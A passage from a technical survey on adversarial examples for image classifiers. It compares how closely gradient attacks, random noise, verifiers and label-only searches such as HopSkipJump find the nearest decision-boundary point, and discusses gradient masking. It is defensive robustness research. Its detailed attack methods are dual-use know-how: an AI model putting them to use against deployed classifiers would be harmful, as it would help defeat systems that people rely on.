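The measurements are consistent with this. Curvature was noticeably larger in the subspaces that the optimiser found than in random ones, and larger at boundary points near adversarial examples than at points between two ordinary test images. Every boundary point had some positive curvature, which bends the boundary towards the image, and some negative curvature, which bends it away. On ordinary networks, the mean curvature near adversarial examples tended to be negative. When the boundary bends away on average, random directions cross it farther out than the flat rule predicts, which may explain why three of the four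 networks in the earlier experiment were slightly above the flat value.

The rule for random subspaces is compatible with the 50 close directions because the boundary can be nearly flat on average over thousands of directions and strongly curved in a few dozen.

Training on adversarial examples moved the boundary farther from the inputs and flattened it, but the flattening was weaker in random subspaces than in chosen ones. Sampled distances inside the subspaces also varied less, relative to the distances along the axes. Whether the network was a ResNet-50 or a WideResNet-70 mattered much less than the training method.

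### Networks with random weights

A trained network's weights are hard to describe mathematically, so several proofs deal with networks whose weights are independent random numbers. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks with one output, whose sign gives the class. Each layer is much smaller than the one before. They proved that, for any fixed nonzero input $x$, following the gradient changes the label within a distance of about

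$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows. This quantity is the root-mean-square size of the input numbers. For a CIFAR-10 image with a typical pixel value of 0.5, it is 0.5, whereas the whole image has length 27.7.

The proof scales the input so that $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$ and the weights so that the output is typically about 1 in size. It then has three steps:

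1. The output is a normal random number once the earlier layers are fixed, so it is very unlikely to exceed about $\sqrt{\ln d}$.
2. The gradient's length is at least some constant $c$ at $x$ and everywhere nearby. Because each layer is much smaller than the last, its weights pass on enough of the signal even after the ReLU function has switched off many of the neurons. Moving a short distance switches off few others.
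3. Following a gradient of length at least $c$ for a distance of $\sqrt{\ln d}/c$ changes the output by at least $\sqrt{\ln d}$, which is enough to reverse its sign.

The constant $c$ shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee is weak for deep networks. The result holds for gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, and for gradient descent with small enough steps.

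Later proofs relaxed the conditions. In 2021, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that a single gradient step is enough for two-layer random networks, including ones with more neurons than inputs. The same year, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to deeper networks whose layers need not shrink, and explained it by showing that these networks are nearly linear around an input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers convolutional networks.

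If a random network is nearly linear around an input, the flat rule applies, and a random direction needs a change about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the gradient direction does. That change is about as long as the input itself, $\|x\|_2$, which agrees with the GoogLeNet estimate above.

The theorem of Daniely and Schacham gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary but no lower bound, so it does not show that the gradient finds the nearest boundary point. It also does not cover trained networks. Training pushes the scores of different classes apart, which moves the boundary away if the gradients stay the same. It can also make the gradients longer, which brings the boundary closer. Trained weights are no longer independent, so the proof cannot show which effect is larger.

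In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with every image scaled to length 28. They then ran gradient descent on the input, starting from each of 1,000 examples. For most examples, this found an adversarial input within a few units of the original, and the theorem's distance scale, $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, is 1 for these images. Trained networks can therefore behave much as the theorem predicts, at least on an easy task.

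### PGD compared with random noise

Random noise can also provide an estimate of the distance to the boundary without finding the nearest boundary point. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input number changes the label with probability $\mu$, and the boundary is flat, then the distance to it is

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. This is the crossing probability from the previous section, $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, solved for $r$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23, although the noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5.

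The estimate needs only labels and fairly little compute. If noise changes the label 1% of the time, 1,000 noisy copies should produce about 10 label changes, give or take 3, so the estimated distance is uncertain by about 5%.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared this estimate with PGD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the flat formula predicts, both in networks trained normally and in those trained on noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its boundary was farther away than the formula predicted from the noise level.

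PGD had a budget of 1, so the comparison cannot show distances greater than that. PGD's distances are also upper bounds, and the true ones may be below the line. Individual images fit less well than the overall pattern:

- For one CIFAR-10 image, PGD found an error at a distance of 0.159, about twice the flat prediction of 0.081. The paper gives the noise error rate as 0.21% at $\sigma = 0.04$, but the formula then gives 0.115. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.
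- For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, a PGD attack aimed at the class "miniature poodle" found an error at 0.189, closer than the prediction of 0.246.
- An attack on the same panda that could choose any class found one at 0.024. For the flat formula to predict that distance, about 38% of the noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ would have to receive the new class.

The noise estimate is therefore best treated as a rough scale, and an estimate for one class can be ten times too large for the boundary as a whole. Ford and colleagues also found that the formula fails for an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples. That training made the network more resistant to small changes but did not improve its accuracy in noise.

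A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, applies to boundaries of any shape. If noise around an image produces errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for five networks by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found them close to the theoretical maximum. The theorem applies to typical noisy copies, so it does not guarantee an error near the clean image.

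### DeepFool compared with random noise

Franceschi and colleagues compared DeepFool with random noise on VGG-19, using 30,000 ImageNet images. They added Gaussian noise only to the brightest pixels of each image, increased it until 15% of the draws changed the label, and divided its size by DeepFool's distance. Their theory predicts a ratio between $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}$ and $2\sqrt{d}$, or roughly 190 to 780 for this network. For equal noise on every pixel and a flat boundary, the ratio would be about 370.

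The measured ratios were mostly within this range, but they exceeded it for images with many white pixels. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are not random with respect to the boundary. In their theory, noise on pixels that have little effect on the network's output must be larger to change the label.

In another test on VGG-19, they measured the noise level at which 1.5% of draws changed the label, using noise shaped by several norms. They fitted one constant to a linear MNIST classifier, then used it unchanged to predict these levels for VGG-19. The predictions were accurate for all the norms they tried.

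They also applied the formula to images stored with fewer brightness levels, since rounding each pixel acts like random noise. If the nearest boundary point in $\ell_\infty$ is 0.1 of a brightness level away on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the formula allows rounding steps of about 32, which leaves 8 levels, or 3 bits per value. On 8,000 ImageNet images, the predictions roughly matched the number of bits the network needed, and most images kept their label at around 3 bits.

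All of these ratios divide by DeepFool's distance, so the true advantage of the nearest point over random noise may be larger. Ford and colleagues tested PGD against noise on Inception v3 and CIFAR-10 networks, and Franceschi and colleagues tested DeepFool against noise on VGG-19. Neither group ran both attacks or searched along single random directions, so their results don't give a three-way ranking on one network. In both studies, noise had to move an ImageNet image hundreds of times farther than a gradient attack did.

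## How far gradient attacks fall short of the nearest boundary point

Any distance that a gradient attack finds is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. On small networks, a verification algorithm can compute the exact minimum distance. On one of these networks, the distances a strong attack found were about 12% too long on average, and much more than that in some cases. On larger networks, researchers compare attacks with an optimiser's best result or with one another, so they may underestimate the error.

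### Why the minimum is hard to compute

If we knew which neurons of a ReLU network were on (returning more than zero) at the nearest boundary point, we could treat the network as linear and compute the point easily. But 50 neurons have $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, on/off combinations. Good algorithms rule out most combinations without trying them, but none is known to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete, as Marro and Lombardi proved.

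Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn the problem into a set of linear inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Its output $y$ then satisfies

$$y \ge v,\quad y \ge 0,\quad y \le u\,a,\quad y \le v - l(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $a = 1$, the first and fourth inequalities force $y = v$, so the neuron is on. If $a = 0$, the second and third force $y = 0$. A solver searches over the values of $a$ for all the neurons at once.

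Given a distance $\delta$, a verifier of this kind either finds an input within $\delta$ of $x$ that has a different label or proves that none exists. Bisection on $\delta$ then brackets the minimum distance to such an input, starting with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound equal to the distance from $x$ to the point an attack found. Each input the verifier finds lowers the upper bound, and each proof raises the lower bound.

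If the attack's distance is 0.042 and the tolerance is 0.001, six questions are enough. Most attacks end with a similar bisection, but each test in that bisection is a single run of the classifier, while each question here requires a hard search that may not finish.

### Carlini-Wagner against a proven minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, applied this procedure to an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy. They targeted all 9 wrong digits for each of 10 images, which makes 90 cases. They started from the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack and used a verifier called Reluplex to tighten it to within 0.001. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the network trained on adversarial examples, and in a second norm, $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute changes. The table covers only the cases in which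 Reluplex finished.

| Training and norm | Cases finished, of 90 | Carlini-Wagner distance | Proven minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_1$ | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_1$ | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentage for each case, so it may differ from the percentage calculated from the two averages beside it. Six cases are too few to support the 34.9%, and Carlini and colleagues set that row aside. For the $\ell_\infty$ rows, an 11.6% improvement means a distance ratio of about 1.12 or 1.13, depending on which distance the percentage is relative to.

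Some errors are much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, so the attack's point was 1.4 to 1.7 times as far away as the nearest one. The attack also tends to do badly on most of the targets for the same image. On the adversarially trained network, the proven minima for an image of a 9 were 21% to 47% below the attack's distances across the target digits. Running the attack on every target and keeping the closest point therefore doesn't remove the error.

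Carlini and colleagues found that in the worst cases the gradient at first led away from the nearest point, so the attack ended at a local minimum farther away. When they first moved the image a small step towards the proven nearest point, gradient descent found it. Small random steps did not help much, probably because a random direction in 784 dimensions is almost at right angles to the one needed.

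Reluplex timed out on 52 of the $\ell_\infty$ cases on the ordinary network and finished the other 38. The published averages imply that the Carlini-Wagner distances in the timed-out cases averaged about 0.078, nearly twice those in the finished cases. Reluplex had shortened these distances by only about 2% when time ran out, but it had not proven that the shortened distances were minimal. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the attack does better or worse when the boundary is farther away.

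The experiment is evidence about Carlini-Wagner, a slow and thorough attack, but not about PGD or DeepFool. It also used a version of the attack adapted from $\ell_2$, on a network far smaller than those in practical use. Carlini and colleagues take the result as support for the view that gradient attacks come close to the best possible. That interpretation is fair for the average case on this network, but less so for the images with ratios of 1.4 or more.

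### PGD against an integer-programming verifier

Tjeng and colleagues tested PGD directly, but with a different measure: the number of test images that have a misclassified point within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget. PGD can miss such points, so it gives a lower count than the verifier, whose count is exact if it finishes on every image. It did so on one small convolutional MNIST network, trained separately for each budget by a method that makes robustness easier to prove.

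| Budget | Misclassified without any change | PGD's count | Exact count | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column, calculated from the others, excludes images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. At a budget of 0.4, PGD missed 9.76 of the remaining 22.85 percentage points.

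A 43% miss rate and a 12% excess distance can result from the same behaviour. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an image when its minimum distance was close to the budget. Suppose an image's minimum is 0.39 and PGD can only change the label with a budget of 0.43. At a budget of 0.4 PGD fails, although its distance ratio is only 1.10. If many images have minimum distances just below the budget, a small excess distance can produce a high miss rate. Marro and Lombardi measured how well attacks estimate the distance to the boundary and judged the best of them very reliable. That is compatible with these miss rates if most of the misses are narrow, but the counts alone don't show how narrow they were.

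PGD also missed vulnerable images on networks trained in other ways. On a fully connected MNIST network trained on PGD's own adversarial examples, it found 9.03% at a budget of 0.1, while the exact figure was 9.74%. PGD again missed about one vulnerable image in eight.

### Larger networks and wider brackets

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier also handled a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 ReLU units, reaching its time limit on only 0.31% of the images. PGD found 76.52% of the images vulnerable at 8/255, and the verifier showed that the true figure was between 77.29% and 77.60%. However, this network misclassified 73% of the images before any attack, so it is unrepresentative of the networks people use.

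Verification time depends less on the number of units than on how many of them can switch on or off within the perturbation budget. In a convolutional MNIST network with 48,064 units, only 312 per image could switch, and the verifier took 46 seconds on average. In an adversarially trained network with a tenth as many units, 546 could switch, and the verifier took 136 seconds. Training that leaves few units able to switch also makes a network easy to verify, so the large networks with proven minima are unusual. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that verification takes a prohibitive amount of computation for large networks trained in the ordinary way.

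Newer verifiers work with bounds and split undecided neurons into their on and off cases. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, β-CROWN, as more scalable, but better suited to the $\ell_\infty$ norm and limited to ReLU networks.

An alternative that needs less computation lets $a$ be any number from 0 to 1, not just a whole number. Suppose a neuron's input can range from $-1$ to 2 and is 0. The true output is 0, but $a = 1/3$ allows an output of 0.67. The relaxed problem therefore includes outputs that the network never produces. If it contains no change of label within $\delta$, the network has none either, so the method gives a valid lower bound on the distance, but this bound is often much smaller than the true distance.

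*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared such lower bounds with PGD's upper bounds on ten MNIST images per network. PGD's upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained using the relaxation. If PGD finds a distance of 0.10 and the lower bound is 0.02, PGD's distance could be anywhere from 1 to 5 times the distance to the nearest boundary point.

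Most of that uncertainty probably comes from the lower bound. On small networks where Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact minimum $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary, the best certified lower bound was less than half that distance. A factor of 5 between the lower and upper bounds is therefore little evidence for or against PGD.

### A task with a known boundary

In some artificial tasks the correct answer is known for every input, so errors can be identified without a human judge. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses points drawn from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on. The boundary with the widest margin is a sphere of radius 1.15.

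"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but PGD found errors easily. After every PGD step, the point was rescaled to its original radius so that its correct label could not change. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the error PGD found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

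Two-dimensional slices through the space show the same contrast. The network's boundary closely followed the ideal one in a slice along two random directions, but it was badly warped in a slice that included a direction found by the attack.

The 0.18 is the distance to a misclassified point on the sphere. The network's boundary is probably closer, about 0.15 from a typical point, straight outwards. Knowing the ideal boundary also does not reveal the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues proved how far away the errors can be on average, given how common they are. Their theorem is the spherical counterpart of the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise. Errors that cover a share $\mu$ of the sphere are farthest from the other points on average when they fill a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In $n$ dimensions, that average distance is about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$.

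With $n = 500$ and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.104. With an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is 0.23, so the 0.18 that PGD found on the accurate network is below it.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that PGD's average distances were always close to this limit at the many stages of training they checked. Since the true average can't exceed the limit, this shows that PGD did not overestimate the distances by a large factor. PGD may still have missed the nearest errors, because the true average could be lower. Some measured distances were slightly above the limit, which can only be due to noise or PGD stopping too far away, and Gilmer and colleagues mention both.

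The limit is of no use for checking attacks on real images. An artificial set of errors constructed for MNIST covers 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59, while an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

One of the three designs would allow an exact test. It squares its hidden values where the others use ReLU, so its boundary is an ellipsoid,

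$$\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input and the $\alpha_i$ come from the weights. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2 = 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 were outside that range, yet 20 million random points contained no error. The estimated error rate was $10^{-20}$, because the wrong coefficients nearly always cancel out in the sum.

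For almost any input $x$, the nearest point on this boundary has coordinates $z_i = x_i/(1 + \lambda\alpha_i)$ for a single number $\lambda$, which bisection can find. This gives the exact distance in 500 dimensions without a verifier. Gilmer and colleagues used PGD to estimate the distances for this design too, so their results don't give its distance ratio, but measuring it would take little compute.

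### One gradient and a search along its line

The gradient method that needs the least computation takes the gradient once, at the starting input, and uses it either to estimate the distance to the boundary or as a direction to search along. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* compared both versions with the closest "flip points" that several general-purpose optimisers could find. The network had 12 hidden layers with smooth activations, and classified CIFAR-10 images as ships or planes using 200 numbers that summarise each image.

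For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the first-order estimate (the output gap divided by the length of its gradient) was about half the distance, and for images farther away it could be too small by a factor of 20 or more. Searching in the direction of the same gradient until the label changed gave a distance only 1.06 times the shortest the optimisers found, on average. For 7% of the images, though, the search left the valid range of pixel values before it reached the boundary.

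The two results are compatible because the estimate depends on the gradient's length, while the search uses only its direction. Suppose the gap is 1 and at first shrinks by 2 per unit of distance, so the estimate is 0.5. If the rate soon falls to 0.1, the crossing is nearly 10 away, but it is still on the same line, and bisection finds it without assuming anything about the rate.

In the same study, a bounded attack minimised the loss for "plane" within a distance of 0.5 from an image of a ship. It ended 0.494 from the image, when the closest flip point was 0.178 away. The attack went 2.8 times as far as that point, but its direction was only 12.7° off, so almost all of the error was in distance. If the boundary were flat, bisecting back along the attack's line would find a boundary point about 0.182 from the image, and in the study the line did cross the boundary at much less than 0.494.

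The flip points are not proven to be the nearest boundary points, so the true ratio could be higher than 1.06, although the optimum is easier to find in a network with only 200 inputs.

### A bound on the error near the boundary

Brau and colleagues asked when a search along the first gradient is guaranteed to work. Let $d$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary and $t$ the distance to the first crossing along the gradient's direction. For a smooth classifier with two classes, they prove that inputs close enough to the boundary satisfy

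$$d \le t \le \rho\,d,$$

where $\rho$ can be any number between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2, and the choice determines what "close enough" means.

The proof needs the gradient at $x$ to point roughly the right way and the boundary to be nearly flat over a distance $d$. Their preferred value, $\rho \approx 1.46$, allows the gradient's direction to be wrong by up to 43° and the boundary to depart from its tangent plane by up to 6.7% of $d$. The crossing is then at most

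$$\frac{1 + 0.067}{\cos 43°}\,d \approx 1.46\,d$$

away. The guarantee holds at least out to a distance of 0.135 times the gradient's smallest length near the boundary, divided by the largest size of the second derivative. If the gradient's length is at least 1 and the second derivative is at most 10, that is 0.0135.

The result also gives a lower bound, which no attack can supply: the boundary is at least $t/1.46$ away. To use this bound, one has to know that the input is within the guaranteed distance, which nobody can compute for a trained network. Brau and colleagues estimated that distance from test images, as the smallest distance at which $t/d$ exceeded 1.46. For a CIFAR-10 network it was 0.13, and about 850 of the 5,424 images they tested were that close to the boundary. As a check, they ran four attacks with budgets of $t/1.46$. Within the estimated range, no attack succeeded on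 two of the four networks, but there were a handful of successes on the other two, so the estimate was slightly too large.

### Attacks scored against other attacks

To judge their method, Brau and colleagues used the smallest distance that any of three attacks found for each image as the reference for $d$. The attacks were DeepFool, DDN (which adjusts its budget as it runs), and a long-running penalty attack much like Carlini-Wagner. The table shows each method's average $\ell_2$ distance divided by the average reference distance, for images near the boundary.

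| Dataset | One gradient, then bisection | DeepFool | DDN | Penalty attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.51 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.71 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| Traffic signs | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

The single-gradient search did much worse here than on the ship-and-plane network, where the figure was 1.06. The full images have many more inputs, and these networks are probably less smooth, so the first gradient is a worse guide. DeepFool's excess of 22% to 30% is larger than Carlini-Wagner's 12% against proven minima, but it is small compared with the factor of about 8 for the best of 1,000 random directions on a flat boundary with as many inputs as MNIST. The penalty attack needed 30,000 to 50,000 network evaluations per image, while DeepFool needed two or three per class.

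Croce and Hein ranked attacks by how low each pushed a network's accuracy at several perturbation budgets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 in $\ell_2$, they tested six networks at five budgets each. Their own attack, FAB, with 100 restarts was best or tied for best in 23 of the 30 cases, PGD with 100 restarts in 11, Carlini-Wagner in 4 and DeepFool in 1. But on a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was best in 14 of 15 cases and FAB in 1.

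On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average distance was 0.28 for DeepFool and 0.21 for both Carlini-Wagner and FAB. The largest difference was on an MNIST network whose training had masked its gradients, where DeepFool averaged 4.95, Carlini-Wagner 1.76 and FAB 1.12. Each of these averages would have seemed a plausible measure of that network's robustness on its own, but the largest is more than four times the smallest.

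AttackBench, the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, also scores each attack against the best result from the pool. It runs every attack under the same conditions on both robust and non-robust networks, so that the ranking depends less on the choice of network. Attacks rank higher if they find small changes with few queries.

A best-of-many reference improves as the pool grows, and it catches some misses. In the experiments of Brau and colleagues, combining three attacks gave average distances 2% to 5% below those of the best single attack. The reference is less reliable when the attacks fail together. Most attacks start at the image and follow the same gradients, so if the gradient leads away from the nearest boundary point, as Carlini and colleagues saw in their worst cases, several attacks may reach the same distant part of the boundary and give similar distances. Adding an attack that starts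 from an image of another class, such as the method of Brendel and colleagues, probably helps more than adding another that starts at the original image.

The remaining error on large networks is unknown. If the table's reference distances were 12% too long, as Carlini-Wagner's were on the small verified network, DeepFool's true ratios would be 1.37 to 1.46 instead of the 1.22 to 1.30 shown.

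## Where gradients mislead and search without gradients does better

The errors in the previous section came mostly from gradients that pointed roughly the right way. On some networks the gradients give no useful direction although the boundary is near, which researchers call gradient masking. The argument against trusting a gradient attack's distances has four premises:

1. A gradient attack chooses its direction from derivatives at the points it visits.
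2. These are derivatives of a number computed from the scores, usually a loss, whereas the boundary depends only on the labels.
3. The label can change nearby while the derivatives of that number are zero, undefined, random or misleading.
4. A failed attack looks the same on such a network as on one whose boundary really is far away.

The first two premises are true by construction, and the fourth restates that attacks give only upper bounds. The dispute is about how often the third holds and whether, when it does, every gradient attack fails or only badly chosen ones.

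### How the direction gets lost

Saturation is the simplest case. Suppose a classifier has one input $x$ and two classes, A and B, with scores $20 - 20x$ and 0, so the boundary is at $x = 1$. At the starting point $x = 0$, the probability of A is 0.999999998. Most networks run in 32-bit or lower-precision arithmetic, which rounds this to exactly 1. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to A's score is the probability of A minus 1, so the computed derivative is zero and PGD doesn't move.

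DeepFool has the opposite problem when run on the probabilities instead of the scores. Even in exact arithmetic, the gap between the two probabilities is about 1 and its slope is $8 \times 10^{-8}$, so the linear estimate puts the boundary 12 million units away. A search that ignores gradients tries $x = 3$, gets label B, and bisects to find the boundary.

Defensive distillation produces this kind of saturation in real networks. It trains a second network to reproduce a first network's probabilities, dividing all scores by a constant such as 100 during training. The finished network runs without the division, so its scores are far larger than they need to be.

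Other networks contain a step with no useful derivative. For example, rounding every pixel to black or white has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because the output stays constant until a pixel crosses the threshold. Random layers give a different gradient on every run. Region-based classification, for instance, labels many random points around the input and takes a majority vote.

The loss can also be jagged. Let the score of B minus the score of A be

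$$g(x) = x - 1 + 0.1\sin(100x).$$

Suppose a classifier's score is $g(x) = x - 1 + 0.1\sin(100x)$, a steady upward trend plus a small ripple, with the decision boundary where $g(x) = 0$. From $x = 0$, the boundary is about 0.95 away. The slope of $g$ ranges from $-9$ to 11 and has the wrong sign at 47% of points. A search that starts at $x = 0$ and climbs in tiny steps stops at $x = 0.017$, the top of the first ripple. Comparing the scores at two points 0.5 apart always gives the right direction, because the trend changes the score by 0.5 between them and the ripple can change that difference by at most 0.2.

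Several results should make a tester suspect masking:

- A search that sees only labels or scores finds closer points than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker could have run the same search, so the gradients must have been a poor guide.
- Random noise within the budget finds errors that the attack missed.
- A larger budget barely increases the number of successes.
- Some images survive an unlimited budget, although a large enough change can turn any image into one from another class.
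- A single gradient step does better than many small ones.

### Random sampling with an exact solve in each region

As the previous section explained, the nearest boundary point of a ReLU network is easy to compute once one knows which neurons are on there. Each on/off combination has its own region of inputs, and the difficulty lies in knowing which region to look in. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, choose the regions by random sampling:

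1. Find the closest training image in each of several rival classes, and bisect between it and the original image to get a boundary point.
2. Draw a random point near the best boundary point so far. With the setting used for MNIST, the median step is 1.6% of the current distance from the original image. Four draws in five go to the side facing that image.
3. Skip the point if the search has already visited its region. Otherwise, find the point in the region that is closest to the original image and has a different label.
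4. Keep the result if it is closer than the best so far, and repeat for 400 or 500 regions per starting point.

In step 3, the solver produces a lower bound on the distance as it runs, so it can abandon a region as soon as the bound exceeds the smallest distance already found.

The most striking result came from an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes. Croce and colleagues attacked it in $\ell_2$ on the first 500 test images. The table gives the percentage of images the network still classified correctly under each attack, compared with 98.4% without an attack.

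| Budget ($\ell_2$) | DeepFool | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini-Wagner | Region-wise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 | 73.6 |
| 1.5 | 93.2 | 88.6 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 25.8 |
| 2.0 | 91.8 | 81.2 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 90.4 | 75.8 | 24.8 | 53.8 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 | 84.8 | 65.8 | 6.4 | 46.8 | 0.0 |

Interpolating in the table gives median distances of roughly 1.25 for the region-wise search, 2.1 for PGD with 10,000 starts and 2.8 for Carlini-Wagner. On a typical image, PGD and Carlini-Wagner therefore went at least 1.7 and 2.3 times as far as necessary, respectively. On the small network in the previous section, gradient attacks exceeded the proven minimum distance by about 12% on average. An earlier study took the best result of 11 attacks on the network in the table, and 35% of images were still classified correctly at a budget of 1.5.

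On most other networks the gain was small. The region-wise search was best or tied on all 15 traffic-sign comparisons, with a lead of at most 4.2 percentage points. On three medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks it was never more than 1.4 points behind the best attack, but Carlini-Wagner was slightly better on average. On an MNIST network trained against $\ell_2$ changes, PGD with 10,000 starts beat it by up to 5 points. Croce and colleagues also tested it on two CIFAR-10 networks with 2.9 million units, where it did about as well as PGD with 1,000 starts. The largest gap there was 3 points, or three images out of 100, in favour of the region-wise search.

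The CIFAR-10 results also show one of the warning signs. On the network trained against $\ell_2$ changes, raising the budget from 1.0 to 1.25 lowered accuracy only from 35.8% to 33.6% under single-start PGD, but from 20.4% to 11.4% under Carlini-Wagner.

The method is slow, taking 150 hours for 500 images (18 minutes each) on a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network. Carlini-Wagner took 55 hours, PGD with 10,000 starts took 18 hours for each budget, and DeepFool finished in under a minute.

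Croce and colleagues call the attack gradient-free because it doesn't descend a loss. It still uses derivatives, since the constraints that define each region come from the gradients of the neurons' inputs with respect to the image. The experiment is therefore evidence against descending a loss, but much weaker evidence against using derivatives.

### Label-only search as guided sampling

One round of HopSkipJump, the label-only search from the first section, goes as follows:

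1. Bisect between the original image and an input with a different label to get a boundary point $z$. The first such input can be a blend of the image with random noise.
2. Draw $B$ random unit vectors $u_b$ and query the classifier at $z + \delta u_b$, where $\delta$ is tiny. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 1/3,072 of the last distance from the original. Let $\phi_b$ be $+1$ if the label is new and $-1$ if it is the original one.
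3. Estimate the boundary's normal by
$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b - \bar\phi)\,u_b,$$
where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $\phi_b$. Subtracting it reduces the error when bisection has left $z$ slightly off the boundary.
4. Step from $z$ along the estimate, halving the step until the point has the new label, and start the next round from there.

The average in step 3 works because the sign $\phi_b$ makes every vector point towards the new label. The components along the normal then add up, and those along the boundary cancel.

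Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive how accurate such an estimate is. For a point exactly on a locally flat boundary and a classifier that always gives the same answer, their formula for the expected cosine between the estimate and the true normal becomes

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\pi (d-1)}{2n}}},$$

with $n$ probes in $d$ dimensions. If the whole boundary is flat, searching from the original image along the estimated normal finds a crossing at about $r/\cos\theta$, where $r$ is the minimum distance. This allows a direct comparison with the unguided draws of the earlier section, here for a CIFAR-10 image:

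| Random vectors | Best single direction | Search along the estimated normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $21r$ | $7.0r$ |
| 1,000 | $16r$ | $2.4r$ |
| 10,000 | $14r$ | $1.2r$ |
| 1,000,000 | $11r$ | $1.002r$ |

Both methods draw the same random vectors. Unguided sampling keeps only the best one, while the estimate uses one bit of information from each. The estimate needs about 1,600 probes to get within $2r$, while unguided sampling needs about $10^{193}$ directions. The number of probes grows in proportion to $d$, while the number of unguided directions grows exponentially.

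qFool, an attack from Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, follows this recipe almost literally. It adds noise until the label changes, bisects to the boundary, estimates the normal there, and then searches from the original image along the estimate. Since real boundaries aren't flat, it repeats the process from each new boundary point.

qFool can also draw its probes from a smaller subspace, on the argument that a fixed number of vectors covers fewer dimensions better. That argument is incomplete. In a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the flat formulas give a distance of

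$$r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m} + \frac{\pi d}{2n}},$$

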